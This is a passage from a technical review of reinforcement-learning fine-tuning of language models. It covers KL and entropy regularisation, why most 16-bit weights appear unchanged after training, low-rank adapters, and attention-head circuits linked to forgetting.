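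The KL penalty has given mixed results with GRPO too. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower. In Shen and colleagues' programming runs, the penalty preserved most of the base model's coverage, which was already nearly complete. In their mathematics runs, it allowed more forgetting than replay did. Because the penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, it can't protect abilities that the model acquires during training.

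In Yue and colleagues' comparison, DAPO, which raises the upper clipping limit, had the best pass@1 on the training problems, at 31.4% against 26.1% for GRPO. But its pass@256 on held-out problems was 1.3 points lower than GRPO's. It also needed three to six times as many samples per batch, because it discards groups in which all the replies earn the same reward. DAPO changes both the clipping and the sampling, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of the clipping alone.

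An ordinary entropy bonus didn't stop Ziegler and colleagues' model from writing gibberish. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) uses entropy more selectively, adding a limited amount to the advantage of high-entropy tokens. Words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, as do steps where the model checks its own work. No gradient flows through the entropy itself, so training reinforces choices the model made while uncertain more strongly without directly rewarding uncertainty.

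*Escaping Policy Contraction* describes CaPPO, a version of PPO meant to preserve the range of the model's outputs. CaPPO computes separate gradients for reward, entropy and the KL divergence and combines them to improve all three, while a controller steers entropy towards a target. The paper measures the share of the SFT model's replies that keep a non-negligible probability after reinforcement learning. In tests on human-preference data with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, this share was 0.2 to 0.3 higher with CaPPO than with PPO, and the win rate was 2 to 4 points higher.

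## Changes in the weights and internal circuits

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares the weights of ten publicly released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning or training on preferences left 68.5% to 96.0% of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

The result seemed to show that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network. Later studies traced much of this effect to small training steps and the 16-bit format of the stored weights.

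### How many weights changed

Some of the ten models were trained with DPO or KTO, which learn from a fixed set of replies instead of sampling new ones. DPO uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply, and KTO uses single replies marked as good or bad. PRIME samples replies from the current policy and also rewards steps within a reply. The table gives the percentage of unchanged weights in six of the models under two tolerances. A weight counts as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by no more than the tolerance.

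| Method | Model | Tolerance 0.00001 | Tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| DPO | Tülu 3 8B | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| DPO | Tülu 3 70B | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 96.0 | 71.8 |

The headline figures use the looser tolerance. This doesn't affect a weight of 0.02, because the smallest change the 16-bit format can record there is 0.00012, which is above the tolerance. For a weight of 0.001, the smallest recordable change is 0.0000076, which is below the tolerance, so the weight can change and still count as unchanged. In the PPO model, 28% of all weights changed by an amount between the two tolerances.

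The changes were spread about evenly over the layers and over the matrices within each layer, except for the layer-normalization weights, which rescale the hidden state and hardly changed. In four models, none of them trained with PPO, the matrices of changes had on average 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank. Rank is the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts, and it has little to do with how many entries are nonzero. For example, if training changed only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it would alter 0.02% of the weights, but the change would have full rank.

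### Retraining only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that change is enough to match full training. After a full run with DPO and another with PRIME, they marked every weight that had changed. They then repeated each run from the starting model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero. The restricted runs scored slightly higher on average than the full ones, with 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME.

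The two versions also ended with similar weights. With the looser tolerance, 94.0% of the weights agreed for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Much of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights are the ones that the full run left unchanged. If 80% of the weights are frozen, an overall match of 94% means 70% of the trained weights agree. With a tolerance of 0.0001 the match was 100%, but at the learning rate in these runs a weight needs about 200 steps in one direction to move that far. The starting model might also have matched the fully trained one at this tolerance, but the study gives no figure for it.

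This experiment is an intervention, and it shows that training the marked weights is sufficient. It doesn't show that those weights are special, because no run trained a random selection of the same size. Selecting the weights also requires a complete training run first, so it saves no computation by itself.

Separate runs tend to change the same weights, but not necessarily in the same way. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared 60.5% of their changed weights, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compared pairs of models after reinforcement learning and found that their changes at the same layer were almost orthogonal (cosine similarity near zero). Changes can be orthogonal even when they affect the same weights, as with (+1, +1, 0, 0) and (+1, −1, 0, 0).

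Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the sparsity of the weight changes mainly to training on text that the model would be likely to write. SFT on a model's own correct replies left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on replies unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. These comparisons mix the researchers' own runs with public models, so the learning rate and the number of steps may differ too. A more controlled test ruled out the KL penalty as the cause, since GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

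### Small steps and 16-bit numbers

Most weights can stay unchanged even when their gradients are nonzero. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet about 99% of the weights did not change in the version the model computes with.

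That version uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. It can represent only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gaps between them grow with the size of the number, so a large weight needs a larger change than a small one before its stored value moves. As a rule of thumb, weight w needs a change of about

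|w| / 256

For a weight of 0.02, this is 0.000078. Adam scales each step by the weight's recent gradients, so a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, here 0.000003. It therefore takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the weight's rounded value. The exact spacing around 0.02 is 0.000122, so a weight that starts in the middle of its rounding interval has to move half that distance, which takes about 20 steps. In the five models, 95% to 98% of the weights were too large for one typical step to change their rounded values.

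Rounding might also explain why layer-normalization weights appear frozen. They are usually close to 1, and a weight of that size would need about 1,300 steps of 0.000003 in one direction to change its rounded value.

Training software usually preserves these small steps by keeping a 32-bit copy of every weight, adding each step to that copy and rounding the result to 16 bits for the next pass through the network. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) notes that nearly all the 32-bit weights can change while about 99% of the 16-bit weights stay the same. Whether a weight's 16-bit value has changed by the end of a run depends on how consistently training pushes the weight in one direction. Over 400 steps of 0.000003, a weight pushed in one direction moves by 0.0012, about 15 times the distance needed to change the 16-bit value of a weight of 0.02. If each push is equally likely to go up or down, the typical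 distance is √400 × 0.000003 = 0.00006, which is slightly too little to change it.

Gradients seem to be much less consistent in direction in reinforcement learning than in SFT. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that the cosine similarity between each new gradient and a running average of the earlier ones was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

Two kinds of experiment confirm that rounding and step size cause at least part of the sparsity. When Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate, more weights changed, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. The learning rates that work for reinforcement learning therefore leave most weights unchanged at each step. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They cite Shenfeld and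 colleagues, who found that training with 32-bit numbers throughout mostly removed the sparsity but didn't improve performance.

SFT usually runs at a higher learning rate, so its dense weight changes partly reflect larger steps. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps would be more informative.

### A count suited to bfloat16

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting two weights as equal if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39%, so two stored weights pass this test only if they are identical.

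By this count, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The gap is still large, but the lower end of the reinforcement learning range is about half the earlier figure. None of the models counted was trained with PPO.

Longer training probably accounts for some of that drop. The two lowest figures, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from versions of the ProRL model, one of which had trained for more than 3,000 steps. In three other models that started from the same weights, 45.5% to 53.8% of the weights were unchanged. But duration isn't the only influence. Mukherjee and colleagues counted 86.0% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model, as unchanged after about 8,000 steps.

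The 99% figure is for a single step, so it isn't comparable with these totals for whole runs. In *AuroraRL* (2026), which trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of weights that changed at each step soon fell below 1% and stayed there for 800 steps. The total number of changed weights keeps growing because different weights can cross their rounding thresholds at different steps.

### What the number of changed weights says about learning

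A network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so tiny changes to many weights can have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each either 1 or -1, and training changes each of their weights by 0.0001. The sum moves by 0.1 if every change has the same sign as its input, but typically by only about 0.003 if the signs are unrelated.

In a 2026 study, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether performance depends on the number of weights changed by comparing two optimizers. One was AdamW, a common version of Adam, and the other was plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies each gradient by the learning rate without rescaling it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, and it averaged 69.5% on six benchmarks with AdamW and 70.0% with SGD. Performance was similar even though AdamW changed 8.7% of the weights and SGD changed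 about 0.01%.

The exact ratio is uncertain because these counts again leave out changes below the tolerance of 0.00001, and SGD may have made many of those. The researchers suggest that AdamW's rescaling enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise hide. Their results for two intermediate optimizers fit this explanation, since the one that rescales gradients changed more than a tenth of the weights while the other changed almost none.

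The same comparison with PPO and a separate critic gives the most direct evidence on fine-tuning with PPO and a value head. The percentages of changed weights in the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows.

| Optimizer | Policy | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 12.1 | 61.1 |
| SGD | 0.08 | 8 |

The critic changed far more than the policy under either optimizer. The critic has to learn to predict a new quantity, while the policy only adjusts probabilities it already computes. Developers often give the critic a higher learning rate, which would also make it change more, so the table doesn't show the cause. If the critic shared the policy's layers, its larger changes would fall on the weights that produce the text, but this experiment didn't test that.

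When few of a model's 16-bit weights change, most weights have moved by only a small fraction of their size. The model may still have learned a lot, and the new skill may also depend on weights that didn't change. Fewer changes also mean less data to send when the machines that train a model pass its new weights to the machines that generate text. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the 16-bit values that had changed, which cut each transfer for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to an average of 108 megabytes, with no loss of information.

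Mukherjee and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sparse changes might also explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT. The evidence for this is weak. In Shenfeld and colleagues' small image task, how far the weights moved predicted forgetting much less well than the KL divergence did. If the sparsity disappears with 32-bit numbers, it probably isn't what preserves old abilities, unless 32-bit training also causes more forgetting.

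### Why the same weights change

Rounding hides many of the weight changes, and Zhu and colleagues wanted to explain why the visible ones appear in similar places in different runs. They compared one block of a 1.5-billion-parameter model across five runs with different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. The average was about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns of the weight matrices.

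Their explanation, which they call the Three-Gate Theory, begins with a limit on how far one update can move the policy. For a small change δ along one direction in the space of weights,

KL ≈ ½ f δ²

where f, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to movement in that direction. If an update may shift the policy by 0.0002 nats, a direction with f = 1 allows a movement of 0.02, and a direction with f = 100 allows only 0.002.

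In practice this limit is looser than the theory requires. The derivation for training without a KL penalty assumes that clipping keeps every probability ratio inside the clip range, but PPO's clipping doesn't guarantee this.

The next part of the theory says that the structure of the pretrained weights steers updates into the directions where the output responds weakly. Any weight matrix W can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

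W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

where each pair of vectors u_i and v_i defines a direction of input and output, and the singular value σ_i gives its strength. The patterns with the largest singular values are the principal directions. Zhu and colleagues argue that SFT changes these directions and reinforcement learning avoids them. Rounding, the third part, then hides the small changes elsewhere, so the update looks sparse.

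They use a standard theorem to limit how far an update ΔW can turn the space spanned by the top k directions:

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1})

If the update has a size of 0.1 and the gap between the two singular values is 2, the angle is at most about 3 degrees. The theorem limits how far a small update in any direction can turn the principal directions. It doesn't imply that an update will avoid them, so the evidence for that claim comes from measurements.

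### Do updates avoid the principal directions?

Zhu and colleagues compared the singular values and principal directions of several models' weight matrices before and after training. After reinforcement learning, the singular values were almost the same and the directions had turned only slightly. SFT changed both much more. One comparison used two versions of a 14-billion-parameter base model, one trained with SFT and the other with reinforcement learning, that performed about equally well on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found similarly small changes after reinforcement learning in models that use search tools or write software, and after DPO and SimPO.

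This evidence is correlational, and it has a simpler explanation. A smaller update turns the principal directions less even if nothing steers it away from them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing SFT and reinforcement-learning updates of equal size.

The researchers also measured which individual weights changed. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest patterns alone and called the largest entries of the result the principal weights. They used these as a proxy for the weights to which the output is most sensitive, because measuring that sensitivity directly would take too much computation. After reinforcement learning, visible changes occurred in principal weights less often than chance would predict, and in very small weights more often.

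Rounding would produce much the same pattern, because principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need larger updates before their 16-bit values change. When the researchers excluded the principal weights that were also small, the overlap with visible changes fell further, as expected if size explained the pattern.

### Rotating the weights

The strongest evidence that the pretrained weights determine where changes appear comes from an intervention. In an attention layer, the value matrix V produces vectors that the output matrix O then reads. Zhu and colleagues multiplied both by a rotation R, which cancels in the product:

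(V R)(O R)ᵀ = V R Rᵀ Oᵀ = V Oᵀ

One experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model changed the stored numbers in two layers without changing what those layers compute. It rotated one layer, and in the other it also shuffled the order of the attention heads, the units that move information between positions in the text. After training, the positions of the changes in these two layers matched those of an ordinary run only as often as expected by chance. In the other layers, the match stayed high.

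The positions therefore depend on how the weights are stored as well as on what the layer computes. But the test can't separate sensitivity from rounding, because a rotation also changes which weights are small. For example, if two neighbouring weights are 0.03 and 0.0004, one step of 0.000003 is enough to change the stored value of the smaller. A 45-degree rotation turns them into 0.0215 and −0.0209, and each then needs more than 20 such steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions, which by itself lowers the match at fixed positions.

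In another intervention, the researchers chose which weights to train before training began and froze the rest. The scores are a 1.5-billion-parameter model's averages, in percent, on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| All except principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
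| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Small or not principal | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points, about 1.5 points below training the other half. This supports the theory's prediction that principal weights are less useful to train. However, the differences are modest, and the table gives only one result per setting, with no estimate of the variation between runs.

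The last row is a control that the earlier retraining experiment lacked. Training only a random 74% of the weights came within about two points of full training. So retraining only the changed weights may have worked partly because reinforcement learning can use many different subsets, although the subsets in that experiment were much smaller.

### Low-rank adapters

LoRA provides another way to test how large the change needs to be, because it trains only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix. A rank-1 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, 0.05% as many as the matrix itself. A 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, cited by Zhu and colleagues, found that LoRA can match reinforcement learning that updates all the weights, even at rank 1.

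If so, the near-full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues measured in ordinary training isn't necessary for the result. Exact rank counts every independent direction, however small the change along it. The 2026 study by Mukherjee and colleagues left out the smallest changes by counting only the singular values needed to account for 99% of the update's squared size. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, this effective rank was 88% of the maximum with AdamW and 26% with SGD, while the benchmark scores were almost equal. Much of the rank under AdamW therefore seems to come from the optimizer rather than the task.

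Such a small correction may be enough because the reward contains little information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so the rewards for 100,000 replies carry at most 100,000 bits. The rank-1 correction to a single matrix holds 131,072 bits when stored in 16-bit numbers, and a model has hundreds of matrices. SFT gives the model a target for every token, which can carry far more information. This argument counts only the information in the reward, but the model's own replies also determine which tokens change in probability. Even if a correction has room for the information, training may not find the right numbers to store in it.

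Zhu and colleagues also used adapters to test their theory. They compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, a variant whose correction starts from the principal directions. They trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters for 200 steps at several learning rates, testing the smaller model at ranks of 8, 32 and 64. PiSSA gave no clear gain, and at the higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier than LoRA. They conclude that reinforcement learning works badly when it has to change principal directions. PiSSA may also have collapsed earlier because its correction starts with larger values, so the same learning rate changes the matrix more. Zhu and colleagues caution that adapters may keep up with full training only in the short run.

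### Attention heads kept after training

A circuit is a set of components sufficient to produce a particular behaviour. Researchers can look for the same circuit before and after training to study what the changed parts of a model compute, which can't be learned from counting weights. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the model on science questions with SFT, then continued from the SFT model with a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty.

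To find a circuit, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version in which, for example, a different molecule appeared. A program then mixed the output of each attention head h on the two versions:

ã_h = (1 − m_h) a_h + m_h a′_h

Here a_h is the head's output on the original question, a′_h is its output on the altered one, and m_h is a number between 0 and 1. The program adjusted the m_h values to make the answer to the altered question more likely, with a penalty that kept the number of selected heads small. The selected heads form the circuit. This step is an intervention because it changes the heads' outputs and tests the effect on the answer.

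The original model's circuit had 297 attention heads, 51.6% of the model's total. The researchers repeated the search in each trained model and counted how many of the 297 heads reappeared.

| Model | Heads in its circuit | Share of the original circuit | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 265 (46.0%) | 52% | 46% |
| After reinforcement learning | 296 (51.4%) | 68% | 51% |

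The last column follows from the sizes of the circuits. A random selection of 51.4% of all heads would contain, on average, 51.4% of the original circuit. Both models' circuits contain more of the original than chance would predict, by 6 percentage points after SFT and 17 after reinforcement learning. The model after reinforcement learning also retained more of its older abilities, although its KL divergence from the original was larger than the SFT model's. This is the opposite of what Shenfeld and colleagues' account of forgetting would predict, though Rojas Nunez and colleagues give no figures for the divergence.

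Reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, so if SFT had already reduced the overlap with the original circuit to 52%, reinforcement learning must have brought some of the heads back. In a second measurement, which followed training over two epochs, both methods start from the complete original circuit, and the overlap falls to 59.0% with SFT and 72.5% with reinforcement learning. That shared starting point conflicts with the description of reinforcement learning as starting from the SFT model, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

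The study also reports no repeated searches on the same model, so it isn't clear how much the selected heads vary between searches. Every circuit contains about half of all heads, so two searches could select somewhat different sets. The method covers only attention heads and ignores the MLP in each layer, which holds a large share of the weights.

The link to forgetting is correlational. The program searched for heads that help to answer chemistry questions, which is close to the new task, while the tests of old abilities covered common sense, programming and following instructions. Heads that matter for those abilities may not be in the circuit. A direct test would be to restore the original weights of the lost heads in the SFT model and check whether its scores on the old abilities recover. Rojas Nunez and colleagues didn't run that test and examined only one model and one new task.
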